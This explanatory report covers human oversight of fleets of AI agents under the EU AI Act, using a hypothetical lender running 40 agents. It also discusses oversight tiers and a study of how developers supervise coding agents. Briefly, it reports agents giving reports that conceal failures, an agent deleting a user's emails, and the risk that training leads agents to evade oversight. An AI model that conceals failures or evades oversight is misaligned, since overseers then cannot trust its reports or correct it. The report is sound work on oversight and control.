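# Human oversight requirements when one person supervises many AI agents

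## The problem: one responsible person, many agents

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people monitor an automated system, check its output, intervene while it runs, or override it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it in roughly these terms. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and applies its main requirements to the high-risk ones, including that people can oversee them effectively.

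The duty of oversight is easiest to picture when one person watches one system. It gets harder when the system is an AI agent, which carries out whole tasks without a person approving each step, and harder still when one person supervises dozens or hundreds of agents at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents as acting at a speed and volume beyond what managers call the span of control of the human legally responsible for them. On that account, the mismatch strains accountability even with a single agent and becomes acute when one person answers for many.

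### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists features that most agents share, namely some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a user's goal. EU law doesn't define the term either, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the AI Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover agents.

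The mechanism is easier to pin down than the word. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a loop. A language model receives instructions and produces a plan. Software around the model, which engineers call a harness, turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. The cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the task ends. Without the loop, Reid and colleagues do not count a system as an agent at all. (They also point out that "plan" is shorthand here. It means output of a kind that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.)

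Older systems give one recommendation at a time. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes in an applicant's details and returns a number, and nothing happens to the applicant until a loan officer looks at the number and decides. The decision may be difficult, but it is clear what the officer has to judge. According to Mitchell and colleagues, oversight of such systems centred on whether a single output was correct. An agent, by contrast, generates a long trail of intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and some of those steps have effects before anyone sees a final result. The agent may already have edited a file, sent out private data or made a payment. The overseer also cannot simply rely on the agent's summary of its work, because agents sometimes produce reports that conceal failures.

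A supervisor who checks an AI agent's outputs one by one can miss a problem that only appears across many of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it lost money over the month because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A manager who looked at one random sale might have seen only a generous price, because the problem was the pattern across many sales. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved considerably. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the headquarters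 of the *Wall Street Journal*. These were 2025 models and the sums were small, but the *Journal* trial shows that a good record in one setting does not prove an agent will do well in another.

### Why one person ends up with many of them

Agents already work in customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and the management of critical infrastructure, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). IMDA gives the main technical reasons for running several at once: agents can work in parallel, each can specialise, and a narrow agent needs fewer permissions than one with access to every tool. In some fleets each agent's output becomes the next one's input, while in others a coordinating agent calls on specialists. Engineers often call the coordinating agent a "supervisor", which can cause confusion because oversight law requires the supervisor to be a natural person.

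The agents in a fleet need not work together. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over long periods. Forty copies of one agent, each working through its own files, would not fit that description, but they place the same demand on the person supervising them.

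Firms also have an economic reason to assign many agents to each person. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can be costly and can undermine the main appeal of agents, which is that they work without people. A firm that hired one attentive reviewer for every agent would lose much of the labour savings it had hoped for. The number of agents per person therefore tends to rise, and this can happen even at a careful firm.

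Even one agent can be too much for a person to oversee. Reid and colleagues mention a case in which the director of alignment at Meta, whose job is controlling AI systems, watched her own agent delete all her emails. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) states that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not feasible with hundreds, so the supervisor's job becomes deciding which agents to check. IMDA, a government body, similarly calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. These quite different sources agree that oversight gets harder as the number of agents grows, but none measures how many agents one person can oversee.

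The number of agents is only a rough guide to the load. One fast agent can generate more decisions than ten slow ones, and it is not always obvious how many agents there are, because an agent can call others as tools. The kind of task also matters. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues that oversight scales worst where a task is easy to perform and hard to verify. Software that either passes or fails its tests is relatively easy to verify, while a judgement about whether a stranger will repay a loan over many years is harder, because nobody can check the answer when the judgement is made.

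### What oversight is for

Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to catch what design and testing have missed. Agents make this more necessary because their makers build them to handle situations that nobody listed beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release therefore cannot cover every sequence of actions, and that some assessment must happen while the agent runs.

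Preventing harm and protecting the people affected are overlapping but separate aims. An agent can perform well on average and still treat a particular person unjustly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local policy. There is no single correct allocation, so measuring accuracy cannot show whether the agent treated a given family fairly. Someone has to be able to review that family's case and change the result.

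A named human supervisor also gives the affected person, the employer and the regulator somebody to question. An organisation can discipline an employee, and a court can hold a person or a company liable, but an AI system, as Reid and colleagues note, cannot be sanctioned or answer for what it does.

Much of the trouble with large fleets of agents begins when oversight serves one of these purposes but not the others. A supervisor who catches no errors can still be recorded as the person responsible. An automatic limit that blocks every payment above a certain amount may prevent a great deal of harm but leave nobody who can explain an individual decision. A firm that reports having "a human in the loop" (a person who must approve an action before it takes effect) has not yet shown which of the purposes that person serves.

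### Automation bias and nominal oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little scrutiny. The Act uses the term for automatic reliance or over-reliance on what a high-risk system produces, and requires that supervisors be able to stay aware of it. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's ministry for digital development, describes one cause, which is over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. This makes the bias hard to fix with better technology. If the agents are right nearly every time, the supervisor learns from experience that checking is a waste of effort, and she has stopped checking by the time a rare error occurs. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect, approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one agent prompt after another stop paying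 close attention to what they approve.

Too much suspicion also does harm, because it can lead a supervisor to override good decisions. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that people sometimes distrust a system whose decision was sound. His larger complaint is that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is supervising the system.

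Nominal oversight is oversight that exists on paper but gives the supervisor no real chance to notice or prevent harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a test for it. The person who approves must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result. Where these are missing, the approval is "largely formal". Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. A supervisor with full authority and a stop button still has no evidence to act on if her screen shows only a green tick for each finished case. If she gets the complete logs for several hundred cases, she has no time to weigh them.

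Automation bias is a tendency in human judgement that training or better screens may reduce, whereas nominal oversight results from how an organisation arranges the work, and even an alert and sceptical person can be stuck in it. The two can look identical from outside. IMDA suggests that firms track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long each review takes, since a low rate may point to rubber-stamping and short times to bias or fatigue. Both signs are ambiguous, because very good agents, for example, would also produce few overrides.

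### Three questions that need separate answers

Debates about oversight of fleets often run together a question of law, a question of numbers and a question of substance.

The legal question is whether a sign-off, meaning a recorded human approval of an agent's action or output, satisfies the oversight duty. Sign-offs are easy to produce and to show to an inspector. But a log of several hundred approvals proves only that somebody pressed a button several hundred times, and how much more the law requires is still unsettled.

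One question is whether anyone can cap the number of agents assigned to one person. Such a cap would be a supervision ratio, which limits how many workers, patients, machines or agents one supervisor may be responsible for. A regulator could check it easily, but someone would have to decide what counts as one agent, which is hard to define, as noted above.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes judging oversight by its practical effectiveness rather than by the presence of a named reviewer. It also concedes that effective oversight does not require a person to review every action. Automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without further authorisation can direct a person's attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. If that is right, a supervisor might oversee a fleet of agents effectively while reading few files, or fail to do so despite approving every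 one.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A firm could meet the letter of the law with reviews that catch very little. It could also respect a strict cap but give its supervisor no authority to reverse anything.

### A lender with 40 agents

In a hypothetical case, a lender that offers consumer loans and mortgages to individuals uses 40 agents to assess applications. For each file, an agent reads the application, retrieves the applicant's payment history, requests missing documents, estimates creditworthiness and records an outcome with reasons. Each agent closes 12 files an hour, so the fleet closes 480. One employee supervises all 40 agents.

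Under the Act, the lender is the deployer because it uses the system, and the software company is the provider because it developed the agents and put them on the market.

This is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a measure of creditworthiness to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Because the example covers systems that support a decision, the lender's agents fall under the high-risk rules even if a human takes every final decision. According to the law firm William Fry's summary of the Commission's guidelines, a system that evaluates an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does.

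However, by the European Commission's examples, the category excludes an agent that only helps applicants fill in the form, one that values the house offered as collateral, and one that tracks the lender's exposure after it has granted the loan. The same employee could thus supervise some agents that are subject to the oversight duty and others that are not.

The duty also does not bind the lender yet. In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

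## What the EU AI Act requires of providers, deployers and supervisors

The lender's future duty comes mainly from two articles of the AI Act. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the supervisor can oversee it. Article 26, which governs how the system is used, requires the deployer to choose a suitable supervisor and support her in the work. Neither article places an obligation on the supervisor herself.

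### Article 14: what the provider must build

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during the period of use. Testing before release therefore cannot replace oversight. Because the wording covers a period rather than each moment within it, it does not necessarily require somebody to watch every action live. A provider meets the requirement by supplying a system that people can oversee, whether or not a particular customer then oversees it well.

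The aim in paragraph 2 of preventing or minimising risks extends to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose, and the intended purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider has specified. If a provider specifies that one person should supervise at most ten agents, a customer who assigns 40 to one person is arguably using them outside their intended purpose. A provider who sells agents by the hundred can foresee that some customers will do this, so on this argument the provider would have to design for an overloaded supervisor. No court has yet tested the argument.

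Paragraph 3 ties the strength of oversight to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a lending agent might build in a hold on every refusal until someone releases it, or instruct the deployer to have a trained credit officer read certain kinds of file. This is awkward for firms that buy agents to save on supervision, since a system that does more by itself will tend to need more oversight.

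Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | What this could mean with 40 lending agents |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies | She can see patterns across files, such as a sudden rise in refusals, as well as single outcomes |
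| Remain aware of automation bias | Her screen or her training reminds her that outcomes which are nearly always right still need checking |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recorded reasons tell her what drove a refusal |
| Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can take a file away from an agent, or turn a refusal into an approval |
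| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can halt one agent or all 40 without losing files or leaving decisions half recorded |

The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it requires only that the supervisor can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. A supervisor can be fully aware of that tendency and still not have time to resist it.

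In the official text on the European Commission's website, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" apply to the whole list of abilities, so a provider can scale each one to the system. It is unclear how much latitude this gives. Under paragraph 3, how much oversight is enough depends on risk, autonomy and context. Staff costs are not listed, but a lawyer for a deployer would probably argue that proportionality always involves weighing burdens.

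Article 14's only rule about the number of people needed for oversight is in paragraph 5. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

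This is also the only case where Article 14 expressly requires human confirmation before anyone acts on a system's output. For other high-risk systems, no general rule requires a person to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. Whether approval is necessary depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. If a lender's agents sometimes refuse applicants unlawfully and only a prior check would catch this, paragraphs 2 and 3 support requiring one. If automatic tests catch nearly all such cases and a wrong refusal is easy to correct, the provider has a good argument for lighter oversight.

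### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The duty that concerns supervisors most directly is to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority the task needs, and to give them "the necessary support".

Competence and training concern what the supervisor knows. Authority concerns her position in the firm. A supervisor who has to ask the head of sales before stopping an agent lacks this authority. Support is the most open-ended of the four requirements, and the article does not explain it. It could include a usable screen, access to a specialist, colleagues who share the work, or enough time.

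The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system and monitor how it operates. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act describes, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act). It must report any serious incident immediately. The deployer must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them.

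The suspension rule applies to the *system*, so when 40 agents are copies of the same product and the fault lies in the product, stopping only the agent that misbehaved is probably not enough. Somebody at the lender must be able to take the whole fleet out of use, and the lender needs another way to handle applications that day.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not require deployers to implement them. In their view, the deployer's general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor amounts to passively observing the system and suspending its use when a risk arises.

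This reading seems too lenient to deployers. Article 26(3) preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Those words make little sense if the deployer may leave the measures out, so the freedom concerns how to implement them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more convincingly that the monitoring duty depends on what the instructions contain, so a deployer given vague instructions has little duty to monitor. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal commentary In Principle, similarly criticises the Act for being clear about its aims but much less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI systems.

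### Whether the text limits the number of agents per person

Neither article limits how many systems or agents one person may oversee. The two-person rule sets a minimum number of people for each identification but does not limit how many identifications the same two people may handle in an hour.

A deployer that wants one person to supervise hundreds of agents can reasonably argue that the Act allows it. The legislators set a headcount for biometric identification and chose not to set one for credit, recruitment or anything else. Article 26(3) expressly protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources, which naturally include staff, and the abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". On this view, a deployer that appoints a competent, trained person with full authority has done what the Act requires, and the ratio of agents to supervisors is a business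 decision.

The opposing argument rests on the words "effectively" and "necessary support". Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk, and it must suit the context of use, which surely includes the number of agents running at once. A supervisor must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", which is hard if she doesn't know the situation has arisen. And if competence, training and authority were enough, the Act would not need to list support as well.

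This second argument has a weakness, because the word "effectively" appears in Article 14, which covers the provider's design. A provider whose agents can be overseen well by one person in groups of five would not obviously breach Article 14 when a customer runs 500. Any duty to provide enough staff must therefore come mostly from Article 26, where it depends on two words that are not defined.

Even so, the second reading fits the text better. Under the first, a firm could comply in full by putting one excellent employee in charge of 10,000 agents, which would defeat the purpose of oversight. The deployer's freedom to organise its resources is meant for carrying out oversight measures, so it can hardly cover arrangements that make those measures impossible. The Act sets no maximum number of agents per person, but on this reading some ratios are too high for the work in question.

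That rule is difficult to enforce because a regulator would have to show that a particular supervisor, given her tools and the kind of file she handled, lacked the support she needed. Counting agents would not be enough. The provider could make the rule much firmer by setting a maximum number of agents per supervisor in the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow. But a company that sells agents has a reason not to set a low maximum, since it could reduce sales.

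### When a fleet is high-risk at all

Articles 14 and 26 impose these duties only for high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and that needs an independent conformity assessment. It can also qualify if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, a closed list covering eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit.

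The lender's agents are high-risk even if a person takes every final decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, classification through the Annex III route depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and adding a human doesn't change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of a system because it is high-risk.

Human involvement may still help a provider qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption covers some systems that fall within a listed use but pose no significant risk, if the provider can demonstrate at least one of four conditions. The role people play may help to show that the system performs only a narrow procedural task, prepares for a decision, or improves work that a person has already completed. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft the same way, and adds that such evidence may support an argument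 that the system does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. An agent that estimates individuals' creditworthiness from their payment history probably profiles them, so the lender should not expect to use the exemption.

Under the draft, the Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if they have a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The draft explicitly extends this to agentic systems that act together for a high-risk purpose. A provider could not avoid the rules by having one agent collect documents, another calculate a figure and a third write the recommendation, even if the first would look harmless alone. Procedural functions can be excluded only if they are genuinely separable and do not contribute to outputs that materially influence the individual case.

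This complicates any attempt to read a supervision ratio into the Act. A coordinated fleet of 40 agents may count as one system. Forty identical agents working through separate files do not produce joint outputs in the same way, but they are still copies of one product. In both cases the supervisor oversees one system in the legal sense, so a limit on systems per person would not restrict her workload. A useful limit would have to count agents, decisions or something else that the Act does not currently count.

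Some lending falls outside the category because Annex III refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons. An agent that assesses only companies is not high-risk on this ground, even if it also looks at an owner who backs the company's loan. Sole traders count as natural persons, but the draft exempts a credit score that uses only business data.

The European Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be legally binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded still expects the draft's general approach to influence how national authorities interpret the classification rules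 from 2027.

The guidelines are also limited to classification. They help a lender determine whether its fleet is high-risk. The Commission has yet to issue the separate guidelines on how much supervision a high-risk fleet needs.

### Whether Article 14 suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) depend on a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. They doubt that a person can follow the relevant behaviour in real time, or that someone can technically halt an agent or reverse its actions. They cite the speed of agents and how little people understand about how agents reach decisions. An emergency switch that responds to certain events works only if somebody has anticipated those events, which is hard when a system acts by itself in novel situations. Rolling an agent back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may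 not be one after an irreversible action.

They also think the Act's disclosure rules for language model companies are not detailed enough for sellers of agents, who often build them on another company's model. Article 14 expects these sellers to help users interpret the output and understand the system's limitations, which requires information about the underlying model.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* treats many of the same difficulties as compliance problems. It argues that the existing framework already addresses, in principle, the risks that agents amplify, but that applying it to agents takes dedicated analysis. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which the paper takes to cover everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to agents that carry out many steps alone. This reading brings all such agents under the Act, but how much approval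 they need depends on Article 14. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning, a training method based on rewards, could lead an agent to evade oversight. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

Both papers expect some agents to fail Article 14, but they draw different conclusions from this. Gardhouse and colleagues see it as evidence that the law is a poor match for the technology. From the compliance point of view, it is a reason to keep those agents out of high-risk uses, just as a machine without a working brake should be kept off the market.

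The wording favours the second view. Article 14(1) sets a condition on design and makes no exception for systems that are hard to oversee. The phrase "when technically feasible" in paragraph 3 qualifies only the measures that a provider builds into the system. If a built-in measure is not feasible, the provider has to identify measures that the deployer can apply. Nothing in the paragraph suggests that an agent may go without oversight measures.

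However, the criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is strong as a prediction of what will happen in practice. They point out that providers keep considerable discretion in interpreting the requirements. A provider might market an agent that nobody can really follow, sincerely believing that a stop button, a dashboard and a long manual meet the requirements. A European standard on human oversight, still in draft, should narrow that discretion.

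The strength of the objection also depends on what the agent does. Stopping an agent halfway through a loan application is usually harmless, because a person or another agent can resume the file. A wrongful refusal is harder to correct once the applicant has lost the house she wanted to buy. Article 14(4) requires that the supervisor can reverse the output, but doing so will not always undo its effects. If the harm is serious enough, this is a reason for the provider to place the check before the refusal goes out.

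### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the application of Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, which include the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through product law. The legislators postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

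Several other amendments affect oversight indirectly. One lets the Commission limit how certain requirements, including Article 14, apply to high-risk systems covered by product law where the product rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. This does not help the lender, whose agents are high-risk under Annex III.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. Any official explanation of what "necessary support" means for a person supervising 40 agents would probably appear in those guidelines. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess conformity, and does not define it.

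In the meantime, the Act requires much less of deployers. It does not yet require a private lender to give its supervisor authority, time or a stop button. Its rules on prohibited practices already apply, and so does Article 4 on AI literacy, which the Omnibus has softened. Deployers must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI systems, taking account of their knowledge and training and the context of use, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Data protection law and, for some workers, the EU's rules on platform work impose their own requirements for human involvement.

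Some systems will have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems that were already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals, which explain the amendments, if a provider has lawfully put one unit on the market before the date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way, as long as the design stays unchanged.

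### How the rules apply to the lender

The lender's obligations depend partly on what it bought. If the software company sold agents for assessing consumer credit, the company is the provider and must meet Article 14. The lender might instead have bought general office agents and used them on loan applications. According to the Commission's draft, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. If so, the lender would have to ensure on its own that people can effectively oversee the fleet.

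In that situation, the Omnibus requires the original provider to share documentation and known failure modes and to give some technical access, unless the provider clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Under the draft, however, a line in the terms of service excluding a high-risk use does not keep the original product out of the high-risk class if the provider's marketing effectively promotes that use.

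Assuming the lender is only a deployer, Article 26(2) raises the hardest question. The employee may be an experienced, well-trained credit officer with full power to overrule any agent, but she still receives 480 finished files an hour. If her screen shows only a list of outcomes, her oversight is nominal and, on the better reading of the article, the lender has not given her the necessary support. Her position would be much stronger if the system held back doubtful refusals, showed her the reasons and passed some of the files to colleagues. Judging whether that would be enough under the article requires evidence of the errors she actually catches.

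If the lender is a bank or another financial institution subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law, it fulfils the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. The provision does not mention assigning supervisors, so a bank still has to find a competent person and support her. DLA Piper (2026) describes applying the Act's requirements on top of existing financial rules as a key challenge for the sector.

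The date the agents enter service could matter more than any of this. If the lender puts its 40 agents into service in November 2027 and adds 60 identical ones a year later, the additional agents would share the first 40's exemption, according to the recital's explanation. The same employee could then supervise 100 agents before Articles 14 and 26 applied to any of them. The exemption would end if the agents' design changed significantly. Replacing their language model might well count as such a change, but the regulation does not settle this.

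## In the loop, on the loop, in command: what each tier asks of a supervisor

Article 14 does not specify when the supervisor has to act. She could approve each decision before it takes effect ("human in the loop"), watch while the agents decide ("human on the loop"), or set the terms on which they work ("human in command"). These are the usual names, but people use them so inconsistently that an inspector learns very little from a firm's claim to have "a human in command".

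### Where the terms come from

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from military writing about unmanned weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines an in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, under an operator who can override it. The report quotes a prediction from the *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) that people would increasingly be "on" rather than "in" the loop, monitoring how certain decisions were carried out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics*, the same plan foresaw a single pilot controlling several unmanned aircraft, so it predicted both that people would step back from each decision and that one person would control more machines.

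Official US policy on autonomous weapons never uses the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. The governing directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It refers to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2013) matches to its in-the-loop category, and to "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people still routinely conflate the categories.

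The 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI define all three terms, and *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the definitions. Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the Expert Group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human on the loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. Human in command means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

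### Where usage conflicts

"In command" causes the most confusion because sources define it differently. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), follows the Expert Group in using it for people who define what the system is for, how much risk is acceptable and when to review it, and who can suspend it, but need not look at individual decisions. At a London conference in September 2026, however, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used the term for an arrangement in which an agent prepares the work but takes no binding action without a person's sign-off. Mondaq reports that his example was agents that negotiate contracts. Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023), in an unrelated white paper also called *Human agency and oversight*, link the term to active human involvement in every decision, as when somebody uses a calculator, and rate the workload as very high. One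 person could be in command of 1,000 agents in the Expert Group's sense, since she need not review individual decisions, but would struggle with a handful in the white paper's sense.

"On the loop" is ambiguous too. On datos.gob.es, it means watching in real time, with the chance to step in. In its guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses it for a person who reviews actions after the system has taken them and can reverse them. A supervisor in this second role can only repair harm that live monitoring might have prevented.

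Since the labels are unreliable, a better way to tell the arrangements apart is by what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An agent's action doesn't go ahead if she is in the loop, but it does if she is on the loop. If she is in command, in the Expert Group's sense, the agents carry on under the rules she last set.

### How a fleet runs under each tier

Suppose the lender puts its supervisor in the loop for every decision. When an agent finishes a file, the software holds the proposed outcome until she has seen it along with the reasons and documents. She can approve it, change it or send it back. The agent can start another file in the meantime, but the applicant has to wait, and no decisions go out if the supervisor is ill.

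The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's weapons directive sets a similar default. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses contact with its operator, it must not select and attack targets that an authorised person has not already chosen. Inaction is less clearly safe in lending, because a buyer can lose a house while her application waits for review. A lender might therefore be tempted to let the software release any decision that nobody has looked at within an hour. That would move the supervisor from in the loop to on the loop, even if nobody announced the change, because decisions would take effect unless the supervisor intervened.

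Review typically fails because the queue is too long. One person cannot read 480 files an hour, and the easiest way to shorten the queue is to approve files without reading them.

When the supervisor is on the loop, the agents issue decisions themselves. She sees only alarms, cases that agents have escalated to her, and running figures such as the share of applicants refused. She decides whether to step in, by stopping an agent, taking over a file or reversing an outcome. A decision stands if she doesn't respond, and the agents wait for her only if the lender builds in a short delay during which she can veto it.

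Here the typical failure is a missed alarm. It may sound while she is dealing with another one, or it may never sound, because an agent that misreads a payslip can produce a file that looks ordinary. Sometimes she notices an alarm but has no time to act on it. Human Rights Watch quotes the writer P. W. Singer on C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer said the operator had a veto but only half a second to use it, and that few were willing to challenge the machine. A US Army publication described the operator of the same system as certifying the target, which sounds like approval in advance. The difference between a veto and an approval hardly matters when the operator has half a second to decide.

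A person in command works on a much slower cycle. At the lender, this might be the head of credit, who receives monthly figures on refusals, defaults and complaints, as well as audit results. She decides which loans the agents may handle, what evidence they need and when to take the fleet out of use. The agents don't wait for her, so if she ignores the figures, they continue under the old policy. This is how the tier usually fails. For example, she might set a limit on debt relative to income when interest rates are low, and nobody revisits it after rates rise. The agents wouldn't trigger an alarm, because they would all still be following the rules.

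### What developers do when they oversee agents

Most writing on these tiers describes what supervisors should do, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what they say they do. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk about their work.

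The study found four forms of oversight work. Two of them take place before the agent starts.

- *Advance control* means configuring the agent, for instance with standing instructions or a list of things it may never delete. Many developers still felt that they had little control. They tended to rely on prompts rather than standing instructions, and they knew little about how the agents reasoned or what happened to the data.
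- *Joint planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and splitting the work into small pieces. Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give, and hard to put their intentions into ordinary language.
- *Live monitoring* means watching the agent work and stepping in. Developers rarely did it. They noticed trouble through rough cues, such as an unusually long run, and could not rely on the agent's own account of its work. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.
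- *Later review* means checking the finished output, and developers talked about it more than anything else. They found code that they had not written hard to judge. After each correction they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts as well.

To cope, the developers took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Similarly, a lender's supervisor could open every file but know too little about credit to notice a bad refusal.

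The study is small, relies on self-reports, and covers agents that are more than a year old. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the findings fall into those stages. They also suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were short. The study doesn't show how one person would handle 40 lending agents. But a large fleet depends heavily on someone noticing trouble while the agents run, which is what these developers did least. The developers were also heavy users with good tools, so there is little reason to expect ordinary staff to do better without alarms designed for the job.

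### Choosing the tier by action

The developers checked some work more closely than the rest. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let an agent "run wild" on prototypes. A firm can build this practice into its software by assigning a tier to each type of action instead of to the whole agent. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) similarly propose choosing among the three models according to risk.

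Whether an action needs approval in advance depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse it and how much harm it does if it is wrong. An agent cannot unsend a polite reminder, but a mistaken one does little harm, so requiring approval would waste the supervisor's time. Freezing a customer's account is more serious, but an agent could reasonably do it without approval if somebody can lift the freeze within minutes. Approval in advance is most valuable where an error is both serious and hard to undo. The lender might apply these criteria as follows.

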